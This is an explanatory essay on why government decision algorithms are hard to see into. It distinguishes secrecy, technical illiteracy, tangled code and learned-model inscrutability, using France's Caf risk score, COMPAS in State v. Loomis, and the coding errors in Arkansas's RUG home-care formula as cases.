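# Secrecy and inscrutability in government algorithms: why decision systems are hard to see into, and whether readable ones were corrected faster

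## How government decision systems work, and who needs to see into them

Government agencies use algorithms to calculate taxes and benefits, allocate scarce places, and choose whom to inspect. An algorithm here is a fixed procedure that turns facts about a case into a result, with or without a computer. Etalab's *Les algorithmes publics*, a guide from the French state's open-data department for other public bodies, counts a paper scoring grid as one. Some algorithms run without any official taking part, such as the one France uses to compute the income tax of 37 million households. Others rank or score files for an official, who then makes the formal decision.

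Canada draws a similar boundary. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers systems that make or support a decision affecting someone's rights or interests. These include software that follows written rules, neural networks, and systems that only give an officer a score. The guide leaves out software that only applies a plain legal criterion, such as a minimum age of 18. That exclusion is a bit artificial for the people affected, since a programmer can get a plain criterion wrong too.

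Government decision systems usually turn data into a decision in a few steps. An agency gathers facts from a form, from employers or from other agencies. Software converts those facts into variables, computes a result, and puts it in a standard letter or on an official's screen. The person affected gets an award, a refusal, a demand for repayment or an investigation. In Arkansas, for instance, a formula set how many hours of home care a disabled person received.

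France's family-benefits offices, known as Caf, pay benefits to 13.8 million households a month and use a risk score to help choose whom to check. According to Caf's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026), the score was used to select 166,000 checks in 2024. These made up under 1% of all checks but 46% of on-site checks, the most thorough kind. Inspectors work from a list ranked from highest score to lowest, but may depart from it. The score therefore doesn't reduce anyone's benefits by itself, but it affects who is checked, and a check can lead to a reduction.

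### One decision, written three ways

In an invented heating grant case, Anna is 68, lives alone and moved house last spring. Her income is €1,060 a month, but the office recorded €1,150 because it counted part of a one-off back payment as regular income.

Suppose first that the regulation is a single written rule under which anyone aged 65 or over with a monthly income below €1,100 receives €40 a month in winter. A programmer can turn that into a line or two of code. When the office refuses Anna, anyone who reads the rule can see at once which of its two conditions she failed.

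An agency that wants to weigh several circumstances together can use a scorecard. Officials assign points to each fact, add them up and pay everyone who reaches a pass mark, which is 6 in this example. Anna gets 1 point for her recorded income, 2 for being over 65 and 1 for living alone. Her total is 4, so the office refuses her. Her true income would earn 3 points and bring her total to 6. Anyone who reads the scorecard can see how many points each fact earns, but rarely why being over 65 should earn twice as many as living alone.

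Both of these systems are rule-based, meaning that people wrote the steps. In a learned model, an optimisation procedure derives the steps from past cases. Officials first choose something to predict, such as whether a household fell behind on its heating bill, and collect records of households for which they know the answer. The procedure then searches for the numbers, called weights, that best reproduce those answers. Logistic regression is one of the simplest learned models, and statisticians often report its weights as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and each fact about a household multiplies the odds by its own ratio.

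| Fact about the household | Scorecard points | Odds ratio in the fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| Income below €1,100 | 3 | 2.4 |
| Income €1,100 to €1,299 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Aged 65 or over | 2 | 0.8 |
| Living alone | 1 | 1.6 |
| Moved in the past year | 0 | 1.9 |

In this example, a household with none of these traits starts from odds of 0.10, and the office pays when the predicted chance of arrears reaches 30%. With the wrong income, Anna's odds are 0.10 × 1.5 × 0.8 × 1.6 × 1.9 = 0.365. Her predicted chance of arrears is therefore 0.365 ÷ 1.365, or 27%, so the office refuses to pay. With the right income, her odds rise to 0.584 and her chance to 37%, so the office pays.

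Anna is denied the grant because of the same wrong figure in all three versions. All three are also legible, meaning that a skilled reader who has the full text can follow how an input leads to an output. But in the fitted version, being over 65 lowers Anna's chance of getting a grant that politicians presumably meant for people like her, and nobody decided that it should. Perhaps older people turn the heating off rather than miss a bill, and the officials asked for a prediction of unpaid bills when they cared about cold homes. A reader can see the 0.8 in the text but won't find a reason for it there, and no official ever had one.

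Caf's published annex on its risk score looks much like the right-hand column. The agency's statisticians fitted a logistic regression to 12,000 files that had been picked at random and checked. The odds ratio is 1.3 where the claimant's partner has no job, 0.3 where a guardian manages the file, and 2.7 for households drawing more than €250 a month of the in-work benefit. (A second version, for the period since the agency began pre-filling income declarations, has slightly different numbers.) Most entries have a comment giving a plausible reason, such as that a guardian helps with the forms. These comments are interpretations of a correlation, although Caf says it kept sensitive variables only where benefit rules could explain the link.

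Logistic regression is among the easiest of these models to read. A random forest combines the results of many branching decision trees, and a neural network passes the facts through successive layers of arithmetic. Even printed in full, neither has a single line that shows the effect of income or age. In interviews for *Fairness and Accountability Design Needs for Algorithmic Support* (2018), staff at two tax agencies said they could build neural networks but often chose something simpler, because colleagues more readily accepted a model whose logic they could see. Veale, Van Kleek and Binns interviewed 27 people who built or managed models like these for public bodies in five countries. The interviews date from 2016, so they describe an earlier generation of tools.

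### The layers an agency can hide

What people call "the algorithm" is a set of documents and records, and an agency can publish some while withholding others. The first is the policy choice, such as whom the grant is for or what the model should predict. A specification turns that choice into exact rules, such as whether a back payment counts as income. Programmers then turn the specification into source code, the human-readable form of the program. In a learned model, the code may be short and generic, and the result depends mostly on the fitted weights. The agency also has input data on each person and a contract with its supplier, which may determine whether the agency gets a copy of the code. Finally, there are records of errors, such as complaints, failed tests and decisions that a tribunal overturned. Anna's problem is in the specification or the data, so a complete release of the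 source code might not reveal it.

French campaigners encountered these layers one at a time. La Quadrature du Net (2022), a digital-rights group, asked for the list of variables with the coefficient, standard error and odds ratio of each, plus any processing of the data before and after the calculation. The group says the agency first sent source code with almost all the variable names blacked out. It later handed over two retired versions, with six variables still hidden in one and three in the other, but refused to release the version then in use. In January 2026 Caf put source code online for the first time, for a new model. The following month, La Quadrature du Net (2026) told a court that it still had not seen the variables and odds ratios of the previous model, which was in force at the time of the disputed decision.

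The group also argues that outsiders hardly need the formula, because the choice of target determines who gets picked. Caf's model is designed to find overpayments that total at least €600 and run for at least six months, and these are concentrated in benefits with complicated income rules, which poorer people claim. This argument has a lot of merit. A quarter of the money that Caf's checks put right in 2024 was money it owed to claimants, and the model's target excludes such cases by design. But the campaigners needed the code, not just the target, to learn that the older versions counted how often a claimant logged in to the website and how long ago they last came to the reception desk.

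### Who is looking, and what for

*Interpretable to Whom?* (2018) suggested that designers could give people different levels of access to explanations according to their role. For public decisions, an explanation that satisfies someone in one role can be useless to someone in another.

Anna wants to contest a refusal, so she needs the facts the office used, the condition she failed and the address for an appeal. The EU's Court of Justice considered a similar case in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), in which a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit score. The scoring firm was private, but public bodies fall under the same data-protection regulation. The Court held that the woman had a right to an explanation so that she could challenge the decision. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough,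 but a complex formula or a detailed account of every step would not, because neither is concise and intelligible.

Researchers call that last kind of answer a counterfactual explanation. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) describes it as the standard approach in machine learning for helping people understand decisions about them, and examines how far it helps them contest those decisions. It works well for Anna, because "With a recorded income below €1,100 you would have received the grant" points her to the wrong figure. It would be much less help to a neighbour whose figures are correct but who thinks the €1,100 limit has no basis in law.

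A caseworker needs to know when to override the system, which mostly means knowing what it left out. Agencies differ on how much to show their own staff, and sometimes one agency shows some staff more than others. Veale and colleagues interviewed a tax official who had built a tool that gave call-centre operators an explanation for each client, after a change in how the agency treated deductions brought in a wave of complaints. The same official gave the agency's auditors only the outcome a model predicted and the population it covered, fearing that auditors who saw the individual risk indicators would base their investigations on those and ignore the model's output.

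A judge has to decide whether a decision was lawful on the day the agency made it. To do so, the judge needs the version of the system in force that day, the legal authority behind it, and some assurance that the software actually applied that version. Caf's new code, however complete, could not provide that information for a decision that inspectors had based on the old model. Judges may also have to see material that claimants cannot. Under the CJEU ruling, a firm that claims a trade secret must give the material to the court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see.

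An auditor looks for patterns, which a single file cannot show. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) treats detecting discrimination as a separate task, one that people may rely on when they contest a decision. La Quadrature du Net had formulas and weights for the retired Caf models but no data on real claimants, so it calculated scores for invented typical households and offered the results for information only. Caf itself plans to measure which groups its inspectors actually check, because inspectors can depart from the ranked list and the weights alone don't show whom they check. In the Austrian case, a court-appointed expert wanted the firm to disclose the formula, the value it had given the woman on each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers. There was good reason for such a check, because the firm had sent her information that showed very good credit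 standing. An expert doing this work needs the formula, even though the Court thought it too opaque for the claimant.

The builder has to repair the system. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019) found that engineers debugging their own models were the most common users of explanation techniques in the organisations it studied. But the cause of a fault may lie well outside the model. One police modeller told Veale and colleagues about a system for predicting human trafficking that had begun to flag car washes. Officers had investigated car washes after a tip-off, so nearly all the recorded cases came from car washes. Someone who did not know how the police had collected the data could not have worked this out from the model's weights.

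### Describing the system and explaining the decision

Much of this depends on the difference between describing a system and explaining a decision. A description covers the whole system's purpose, its rules or weights, and the role of officials. An explanation covers one decision about one person. French law requires both. According to Etalab, larger public bodies must publish the rules of their main algorithms online, outside exempt fields such as the prevention of offences. On request, they must also give a person the data, parameters and weights used in that person's case. Etalab's *Fiche pratique : l'obligation de mention explicite* provides a paragraph for decision letters that tells people about both kinds of disclosure. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the duties depend on a system's impact. For systems with little impact,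 a department publishes a general explanation of common results, while for those with more impact it must explain each refusal to the client.

Many laws are vaguer. *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025) notes that policy texts often require explainability without specifying whether the explanation should cover the system or a single decision, or whether it should come before or after the decision. Agencies can also fail to do what a precise law requires. In *La lutte contre la fraude aux prestations sociales* (2026), France's rights ombudsman, the Défenseur des droits, found that the notices people receive after benefit checks give insufficient reasons.

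Someone who has the full description of a legible system and Anna's data can work out why she was refused. Working out the full description from the explanation of one refusal is much harder. Anna could learn exactly why the office turned her down and still not know that the model marks down everyone over 65.

Two questions follow about the government systems that have harmed people. The first is whether people couldn't see into them because someone withheld the text, because hand-written code had grown too tangled to follow, or because the logic never had a readable form. The second is whether agencies corrected readable systems sooner than learned ones. Correction here means ending the faulty decisions, and repayment is a separate matter. A reader can quickly spot Anna's problem in the written rule, which is a reason to expect faster correction, but someone has to obtain the rule first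 and then persuade the office to act on it.

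## Four kinds of opacity, and how the phrase "black box" merges them

When nobody is held responsible for harm an algorithm has done, people often blame the "black box". In *Deconstructing Design Decisions*, Selbst, Venkatasubramanian and Kumar (2024) noted that writers use the phrase to mean different things: "The black box is a trade secret. It's inscrutable. It's both." A supplier can disclose a secret formula in an afternoon, but a model that its makers can't read may stay unreadable for years.

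*How the Machine "Thinks"*, a 2016 article by the sociologist Jenna Burrell, separates three sources of opacity. The first is intentional secrecy, where a company or a state could explain its system but chooses not to. When an agency or its supplier does this, it is institutional secrecy. The second is technical illiteracy, since most people can't read code. The third is specific to machine learning and affects experts as well as the public. Burrell described it as a mismatch between optimisation over a very large number of variables and the way people reason.

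The procedure that fits a learned model does not favour weights that match familiar ideas, such as poverty or bad luck. This does little harm in Anna's heating grant model, because a reader can look at its five facts one at a time. Burrell had much larger systems in mind. In Philosophical Disquisitions' *What's happening inside the black box* (2016), the legal philosopher John Danaher quotes her figures of billions or trillions of examples and up to tens of thousands of properties. If the effect of any fact can depend on any other, a reader has 10 pairs to consider with five facts and about 50 million with 10,000.

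Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, explain what else makes a model hard to follow. Models are easiest to follow when they have few variables and the output changes steadily with an input, without reversing direction or jumping. Anna's model has a jump, because her odds rise by 60% when her recorded income drops below €1,100. People can easily follow one jump, but not thousands that each depend on other facts. Selbst and Barocas's minimum standard for understanding a model is being able to simulate it, which means working out what it would produce from a given input. They admit that this definition is flat. Someone with a neural network's weights could in principle work through Anna's case by hand and get the right number without learning anything about why the model produced it.

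Hand-written code can also be hard to understand. Large teams write it over many years, reuse parts of older programs and connect it to systems that none of them wrote. Burrell says that people who want auditors to read the code underestimate how many hours that would take. She separates this problem from the opacity peculiar to machine learning, because it can occur in any software. A learned model can be hard to understand even when the program that trained it fits on a page. Danaher instead treats messy code and machine learning as two levels of one "intrinsic" opacity.

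Burrell's separation is more useful to anyone who wants to fix a system. Programmers had reasons for most lines of the messy program, and a patient team could recover those reasons or rewrite the program, but nobody ever had a reason for an individual weight in a trained model. So it makes sense to count a fourth kind of opacity, de facto inscrutability, for code that people could follow in principle but that is too large, old or badly documented to follow in practice. Technical inscrutability is then the opacity that remains when a skilled reader has full access to the model but its logic has no readable form.

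### Opacity that someone could fix, and rules that make no sense

Burrell was writing about algorithms, whereas Pasquale (2015), in *The Black Box Society*, was writing mainly about banks and internet companies. He defined opacity as "remediable incomprehensibility". He says firms produce it by locking information away, by relying on laws that oblige insiders to keep quiet, or by obfuscation, as when a firm answers a request for information with 30 million pages. The word "remediable" implies that someone could fix the problem and hasn't. That fits a withheld formula very well, but not a neural network that its own engineers can't read, unless remedies that don't exist yet also count.

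Obfuscation can also make secrecy look like complexity. The 30 million pages are unreadable only because the firm chose to send all of them. Pasquale adds that financiers have responded to disclosure rules by making their transactions more complicated. He wants regulators to limit this added complexity directly where it brings no real gain in efficiency.

Selbst and Barocas also distinguish inscrutable models from nonintuitive ones. An inscrutable model has rules too numerous and entangled to follow. If a model is nonintuitive, a reader can follow its rules but still not see why they should hold. Their example comes from the law professor Paul Ohm, who imagined marketers choosing which shoes to advertise to people based on the fruit they eat for breakfast. The 0.8 that lowers Anna's odds because she is over 65 is a milder case.

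Simplifying a model addresses its inscrutability but may leave its rules just as strange. For strange rules, Selbst and Barocas recommend records of how the developers built the model, including the options they rejected. Anna's lawyer could learn from such records what officials had chosen to have the model predict. Nonintuitiveness isn't a fifth kind of opacity, because Anna can already see the rules she finds strange. But people who demand an explanation often want a justification, and none of the remedies for opacity will provide one.

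### A test by remedy

To find out which kind of opacity is at work, one can ask what single change would let a given person see in.

| Kind of opacity | The change that would let someone see in | What it would mean for Anna |
|---|---|---|
| Institutional secrecy | Disclosure | The office gives her the scorecard |
| Technical illiteracy | Teaching or expert help | An adviser explains what an odds ratio of 0.8 does |
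| De facto inscrutability | Rewriting the code | Programmers turn decades of patches into a clear program that gives the same results |
| Technical inscrutability | New research | Researchers find a reliable way to put into words what a neural network did with her file |

Danaher suggests another answer for unreadable models, which is to redesign the system to work without them. An agency can do that today, and often should. But although Anna could then see into the new system, she still wouldn't know why the old one refused her. Rewriting tangled code has the same drawback unless the new code reproduces the old results, including any faults.

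New York City's school lottery looks like a case of secrecy alone. Cofone and Strandburg explain in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) that the lottery matches pupils to schools using priority rules and random numbers. Officials don't disclose the process to parents, citing trade secrecy and a fear that parents would game the system. Whether or not those reasons are good, parents would need disclosure to see how the lottery works, and a better method for interpreting neural networks wouldn't help them.

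Whether a system is opaque depends on who is looking at it. A withheld formula is hidden from the claimant and the judge but not from the supplier's engineers. A statistician can understand a published logistic regression, but most claimants can't. Technical literacy also covers several different skills, so even a good programmer might not know what an odds ratio is.

Technical illiteracy is probably the most widespread of the four kinds, and in one respect the least serious, because people can rely on someone else's knowledge. Most people can't read tax law, for example, so they hire an accountant. Danaher's suggestions include teaching children to code and having computer scientists spend more time explaining their subject to the public. These are reasonable ideas, but someone with a few weeks to appeal needs an adviser more than a course. People who depend on benefits can rarely pay for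 an expert, and Selbst and Barocas point out that even some training in programming may not be enough to make sense of source code. An agency that publishes its code without providing help therefore helps claimants much less than it helps researchers and journalists.

A system can also be opaque in several ways at once. *Data Privacy, Human Rights, and Algorithmic Opacity* describes AI systems that are technically complex, that companies claim as trade secrets, and whose management outsiders can't observe. If Anna's office had bought a neural network from a supplier that wouldn't share it, no single change would be enough. The test still works if one asks after each change what she still can't see.

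Secrecy has to be removed first, because outsiders can't tell whether a system is unreadable until they have it. A supplier may be right that nobody could understand its model, but nobody else can check that while the model is secret. Disclosure is rarely pointless even when a model is hard to understand. Cofone and Strandburg think people often overstate technical opacity, because an agency can reveal a lot about even the least readable model, including the characteristics of its training data, its main design choices and its error rates for different groups.

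### COMPAS and *State v. Loomis*

COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores how likely a defendant or prisoner is to reoffend. Its supplier, Northpointe (now equivant), treats the formula as a trade secret. The best-known legal challenge came from Eric Loomis, who pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to eluding an officer after police found him driving a car used in a shooting. According to ABA Journal's *Judges can consider predictive data on risk of reoffending in limited circumstances*, the state said he had driven the car during the shooting, which he denied. The judge sentenced him to six years in prison, citing a COMPAS report that rated him a high risk.

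Loomis argued that the score had violated his right to due process. His lawyer, Rosenberg (2016), told the state's highest court that defendants could not challenge the scientific validity of COMPAS because it was proprietary, and that the tool improperly took gender into account. An appeals court had already described the case in those terms when it referred it to the highest court (Wisconsin State Public Defender, *Court of Appeals certifies issues challenging use of COMPAS assessments at sentencing*, 2015). Nobody in this exchange claimed that COMPAS was beyond human understanding.

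In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), all seven justices of the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against Loomis. They found no violation because the sentencing judge had also relied on other, independent factors. Judges could keep using the scores, but ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (2016) reported that the scores would have to carry warnings about their limitations. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

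On the test by remedy, an expert working for Loomis needed disclosure, and Loomis himself would have needed both disclosure and the expert's help. There was little reason to think that anyone needed new research, and after later studies there was even less.

Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, found that COMPAS was no more accurate or fair than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice. They also built a simple linear model that used only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions. It did about as well as COMPAS, and both were right about two times in three. Dressel and Farid contrast their two features with the 137 in COMPAS, but 137 is the number of items on the questionnaire, and the software uses only some of the answers.

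The comparison with untrained people drew the most criticism. Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues, a group of corrections researchers and federal court staff, published a reply to what they saw as an attack on statistical prediction tools in general. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment under similar conditions and got nearly identical results, but on three other datasets the algorithms beat the humans. That is a good reason not to conclude that risk scores are useless, but it doesn't affect the finding about the two-variable model, which is what matters for opacity.

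That finding shows that Wisconsin could have gotten the same accuracy without an unreadable model, by using a formula short enough to print in the judgment. It doesn't prove that COMPAS is simple inside, since a complicated formula may well be no more accurate than a simple one.

The supplier's account of the case, equivant's *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, stresses that other factors supported the sentence and that the score didn't determine it. This addresses the worry that judges give the score too much weight, but not Loomis's complaint that he couldn't check the score. The developer has also said that he didn't design COMPAS for sentencing, according to Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016). Inspecting the formula might never have revealed this.

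The judges also needed help understanding the tool. In a separate opinion, Justice Shirley Abrahamson quoted another judge's remark that most judges are generalists who increasingly face complexities they have difficulty understanding. She also noted that the Wisconsin Supreme Court had refused, over her dissent, to accept a brief from Northpointe, so the court had neither the formula nor an explanation from the company that held it. Selbst and colleagues criticise the court for showing no interest in examining the tool, for instance by asking about its training data. They think judges are capable of this, because courts examine the design of products closely when someone sues over a defect.

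Writers outside the courtroom discussed COMPAS as part of a wider story about machine learning. Washington Monthly's *Code of Silence* (2017) moved within two sentences from proprietary algorithms in criminal justice to machine learning systems that direct police patrols. Dressel and Farid write that supporters of such tools credit "big data and advanced machine learning" for the tools' accuracy. The company refused to show Loomis its formula and a court accepted that refusal, but a reader of this debate could easily think the obstacle was an inscrutable technology.

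### What goes wrong when one label covers all four

The argument against using "black box" for all four kinds of opacity is that each kind needs a different remedy, and the phrase doesn't indicate which. A legislature that assumes every system runs on an unreadable model may pay for research into explanations when it could have required a supplier to publish a short formula. If it assumes every system is hidden as a trade secret, it may order an agency to release a million lines of code that nobody can follow, and believe it has solved the problem.

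The label also gives officials an excuse. If they say nobody can understand the algorithm, they seem to be describing a limit of the technology, for which they aren't to blame, even if they bought the tool without asking to see how it works. Pasquale describes a similar excuse in finance. Alan Greenspan, a former head of the US central bank, claimed that an "unredeemably opaque" invisible hand drives today's markets, which would mean there is little point in regulating them. Pasquale asks whether financiers keep their business opaque on purpose, in which case the argument for leaving them alone fails. Cofone and Strandburg likewise warn that decision-makers can use claims of secrecy to cover up bias or shirking.

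This argument is plausible, but *Loomis* is only weak evidence for it. Rosenberg identified the right kind of opacity and the appeals court repeated his description accurately, but his client still lost. Identifying the opacity correctly doesn't help a defendant much if the court finds that he has no right to the remedy.

Selbst and colleagues worry instead that people argue about what is inside a black box and forget that somebody built it. To build anything large, programmers have to divide it into parts that others can use knowing only what goes in and what comes out. But whoever draws those boundaries also decides what the tool's makers will treat as somebody else's responsibility, and eventually everyone takes the boundaries for granted. Disclosing a formula doesn't undo this, since a defendant could read every weight in a risk score and never think to ask who decided to use it at sentencing.

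People judged by these systems might object that such distinctions make no difference to them. Washington Monthly describes the case of Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York who had spent four and a half years training service dogs for wounded veterans and had gone a decade without a disciplinary infraction. He had a job and a place to live waiting for him. The parole board turned him down, explaining that COMPAS had ranked him high risk. Neither he nor the board knew how COMPAS had arrived at that ranking. He would still have been denied parole if the score had come from a neural network or from an old program that no one could follow.

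This objection is right about what the board owed him. A board that can't give reasons for a score shouldn't rely on it, and a rule to that effect would stop officials from picking whichever excuse suits them. But the cause of the opacity still mattered when Rodríguez had to decide what to do next. Demanding the formula from Northpointe made sense because the company had one. If nobody could have read the model, he would have done better to argue that the board shouldn't use it at all.

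## Arkansas's home-care formula, examined layer by layer

Arkansas pays carers to help low-income people who are disabled or frail, so that they can stay at home rather than move to a nursing home. Until 2016 a nurse visited each person, asked questions and decided how many hours of help to give. In January 2016 the Arkansas Department of Human Services merged two older programmes into one called ARChoices. Nurses still asked the questions, but a formula called Resource Utilization Groups, or RUGs, now set the hours.

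Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and uses a wheelchair, had been getting 56 hours of home care a week, the most her programme allowed. In 2016 an assessor asked her the usual questions, entered the answers into a computer and told her she would get 32. Her condition hadn't improved, and neither she nor the assessor seemed to understand why her hours had been cut. According to *ARChoices*, a briefing by Legal Aid of Arkansas, the charity that took up these cases, the agency found in May 2016 that 47% of beneficiaries, or about 4,000 people, had lost hours. State officials said that many others had gained hours, but they gave no figures for the size of the gains or losses.

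### From answers to hours

The nurses' questionnaire has more than 280 questions, but only about 60 of the answers affect the hours. The formula uses those answers to sort people through a flowchart. Bjorkgren, Fries and Shugarman published the home-care version in 2000 in *A RUG-III Case-Mix System for Home Care*. It has seven categories in a fixed order, and a person goes into the first one that fits. People receiving a lot of rehabilitation therapy come first, then those who need a ventilator or similar treatment. The third category, "special care", includes multiple sclerosis and severe pressure sores, and the fourth, "clinically complex", includes cerebral palsy and pneumonia. The fifth is for impaired cognition, the sixth is for behaviour problems, and the last takes everyone else.

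Within most categories, a person's group depends on how much physical help they need. Arkansas's nurses scored everyday activities from 0 (independent) to 6 (totally dependent). The formula converts the scores for four activities (moving in bed, transferring, using the toilet and eating) into points that total between 4 and 15. The clinically complex category is divided into ranges of 4 to 5, 6 to 10 and 11 to 15 points. Some groups are split again according to whether the person can prepare meals, manage medicines and use a phone. Arkansas's version had 23 groups, each with a set number of weekly hours.

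Suppose a woman with cerebral palsy has 11 points. The next nurse to assess her judges that she needs "limited" rather than "extensive" help to use the toilet, and enters a three instead of a four. If that lowers her total by one point, she drops into the group below. In the Michigan data that the designers used, clinically complex clients with 11 to 15 points received 2.60 times as much care as the average client, and those with 6 to 10 points received 1.17 times as much, counting unpaid help from relatives at a reduced rate. Losing one point therefore cuts the care that the formula predicts for her by more than half.

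Arkansas set its own hours for each group, but the gaps between groups were large there too. Kevin De Liban, the Legal Aid lawyer who ran the cases, found that for some people, scoring a three instead of a four on any of a handful of items removed dozens of hours a month. Even a gap of 6 hours a week comes to 26 a month. Brant Fries, the University of Michigan professor who led the formula's development, didn't dispute this, and said such systems always have people at the margin for whom the result is a problem.

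De Liban kept a list of "algorithmic absurdities". One assessor had recorded that a person had no foot problems because the person was an amputee. De Liban also said that someone could lose hours by catching pneumonia, because the illness moved them into a different category. Fries denied this, but the Michigan figures are consistent with De Liban's claim. A client with 9 or 10 points and no listed condition was in a group that received 1.41 times the average amount of care. Pneumonia would have moved the same client to the clinically complex group, which received 1.17 times the average. These groups had only 19 and 31 members, so the difference could be chance, and it doesn't show what happened in Arkansas.

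The flowchart only sorts people into groups, and state officials chose how many hours each group would get. The top level was 81 hours a week, but nobody had qualified for it by September 2016, and that November only 158 people were in the group that got 46. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported in 2018 that most recipients could get no more than 40 hours unless they met special criteria, such as relying on a breathing machine. Someone like Dobbs, who had been getting 56 hours, was therefore likely to lose some even if the nurse scored every answer correctly and the software worked perfectly. The agency admitted in court documents that it had lost the data it had used to set the hours.

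### Fitted to data, then frozen

Much of this flowchart came from a statistical search, though on paper it looks like something a committee wrote. It was derived from a system for nursing homes. *Refining a case-mix measure for nursing homes* (1994) describes how researchers developed that system using data on the characteristics of 7,658 residents in seven states and the staff time spent on each. They grouped the residents with software for a technique called Automatic Interactions Detection, which looks for the way of dividing people by the values of a chosen variable that best predicts an outcome such as cost. Modern decision trees work in much the same way.

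For home care, Bjorkgren and colleagues kept most of the nursing-home structure and tested it on 804 people who sought care in Michigan in 1996 and 1997. They ran the search again to find the extra splits for meals, medicines and phone use, but did not always follow its results. Where the search would have made more than two groups, they allowed only two for consistency, which made the system slightly less accurate. They also kept the seven categories because they made clinical sense, even though the need for physical help predicted costs better.

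The formula is thus partly a rule-based system and partly a learned model. An optimisation procedure found many of the dividing lines, clinicians and researchers chose the categories, and Arkansas officials filled in the hours. After that the fitting stopped, and a programmer copied the finished flowchart into software by hand, so it could contain the same kinds of errors as any hand-written code. In a comparison of rule-based and learned systems it belongs with the rules, because it ran as a set of rules and people had to repair it as one. But like the fitted model in Anna's case, it can be read even though not every step has a reason. Nobody at the agency could have told the woman with 10 points why the line fell just above her, except that it had predicted costs well somewhere else.

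The designers were predicting how much care people already received, not how much they needed. The Michigan clients they studied got about 4 hours of paid care and 30 hours of unpaid care a week. The groups explained 33.7% of the variation in the two combined, with unpaid care counted at half the rate of a home health aide. They explained 26.3% of the variation in paid care alone, and 7.0% when the researchers left out the rehabilitation groups, whose members qualify by receiving paid therapy. A much larger Canadian test, *Validation of Resource Utilization Groups version III for Home Care (RUG-III/HC)* (2008), found 37.3% for combined care and 20.5% for paid care alone.

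Despite these numbers, the groups can still be useful for predicting costs across many clients, which was a main purpose of such systems. An agency paying for thousands of clients can tolerate large errors in individual cases if they roughly cancel out. But Arkansas used the groups to set each person's paid hours for the coming year, and an error in one client's hours wasn't offset by an opposite error in another's.

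### Ethel Jacobs's case, worked by hand

Ethel Jacobs, a 90-year-old resident of West Helena, and Bradley Ledgerwood, a city councillor with cerebral palsy, sued the agency in federal court in May 2016. The judge dismissed Ledgerwood's claims that July because he had no standing to sue, and forbade the agency to reduce Jacobs's hours before a final decision. Her trial took place in Helena over three days in October.

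Fries testified about how the formula worked. De Liban, hoping to learn what had caused the reduction from one year to the next, asked whether he could use a person's assessment to sort them into a group. Fries said he could, given a little time, and went through Jacobs's answers. After a break, a lawyer for the state told the court that the software had used the wrong calculation and that the state would restore her hours.

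Because the system was legible, an expert with the rules and one person's answers could find a fault that the agency, its supplier and the appeals process had missed. He found it during a trial, without any new tool or method. The hard part was bringing the expert, the rules and the answers together, which De Liban told the court had taken hundreds of hours and thousands of dollars. Justia's *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (2016), the docket of the case, shows that the judge later awarded Legal Aid $8,007.30 for depositions and $75,780 for 378.9 hours of work. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Attorney fees awarded in Medicaid-hours suit* explains that Legal Aid received half the fee it had asked for, partly because it hadn't won on every claim. Jacobs had died by then, and the money was payable on behalf of her estate.

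### Diabetes and cerebral palsy

The mistake the state admitted at the trial was in software from the Center for Information Management, a Michigan company. The company had installed a version of the formula that did not account for diabetes. Fries later told the state that this had adversely affected about 19% of beneficiaries. The company had also miscoded cerebral palsy, which produced wrong results for hundreds of people and lowered the hours of most of them. Its president, Douglas Zimmer, accepted that the cerebral palsy problem was the company's error, but said that as far as the company knew, it had handled diabetes correctly.

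Fries didn't regard the missing diabetes items as an error. He considered the choice between the two versions very marginal. New York used the version without diabetes, and he thought Arkansas could reasonably keep using it, although his report described the more widely used version as a slightly better match. The formula's history gives him some support, because Bjorkgren and colleagues list cerebral palsy among the clinically complex conditions but don't include diabetes anywhere in their list of conditions. A careful reader of their article could have spotted the cerebral palsy fault but would have had no reason to notice that diabetes was missing.

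But Fries was asking which version predicts costs better, while the people who lost hours were complaining that the software didn't match the version the state had adopted. If the supplier installs a different version, the results are wrong even when that version is just as good. In court, the state's own lawyer had called the mismatch a mistake. The agency hadn't published a specification of which conditions counted, so beneficiaries had no official text to check the software against. More than a year after the trial, a state official said he believed the software still didn't count diabetes.

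Agency officials discussed the cerebral palsy fault in internal emails, suggesting that people who hadn't appealed had given up their right to contest the cut. De Liban asked how anyone could have appealed over a software fault that the agency itself hadn't found. One official eventually wrote that compensating people "feels like the right thing to do". Around this time, Dobbs was appealing against another cut, and the agency quietly restored her hours. De Liban suspects it did so to save face over the coding error.

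### Appeals and lawsuits

Of the 196 people who had appealed by one point before the federal ruling, nine had won, most of them Legal Aid clients who won on procedural grounds. The software was wrong for a large share of beneficiaries during the same period, so a success rate under 5% doesn't show that nearly all the cuts were correct. Claimants received an 18-page report of their answers with the decision. They could show a hearing officer that a nurse had recorded an answer wrongly, but they couldn't use the report to check what the software had done with their answers.

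The lawsuits got further. The table draws on the federal docket, a chronology by the Arkansas Department of Human Services, and two Arkansas Supreme Court rulings in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, from 2017 (via Justia) and 2019.

| Date | Event | Effect on the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 2 May 2016 | Jacobs and Ledgerwood sue in federal court | None |
| 1 November 2016 | Jacobs wins because the agency gave her inadequate notice | The agency rewrites its notices and resumes cuts |
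| 26 January 2017 | Seven people, including Ledgerwood, sue in state court | None |
| 7 February 2017 | A state judge issues a temporary order | The agency can't use it to cut the seven plaintiffs' hours |
| 9 November 2017 | The Arkansas Supreme Court upholds that order | The seven stay protected |
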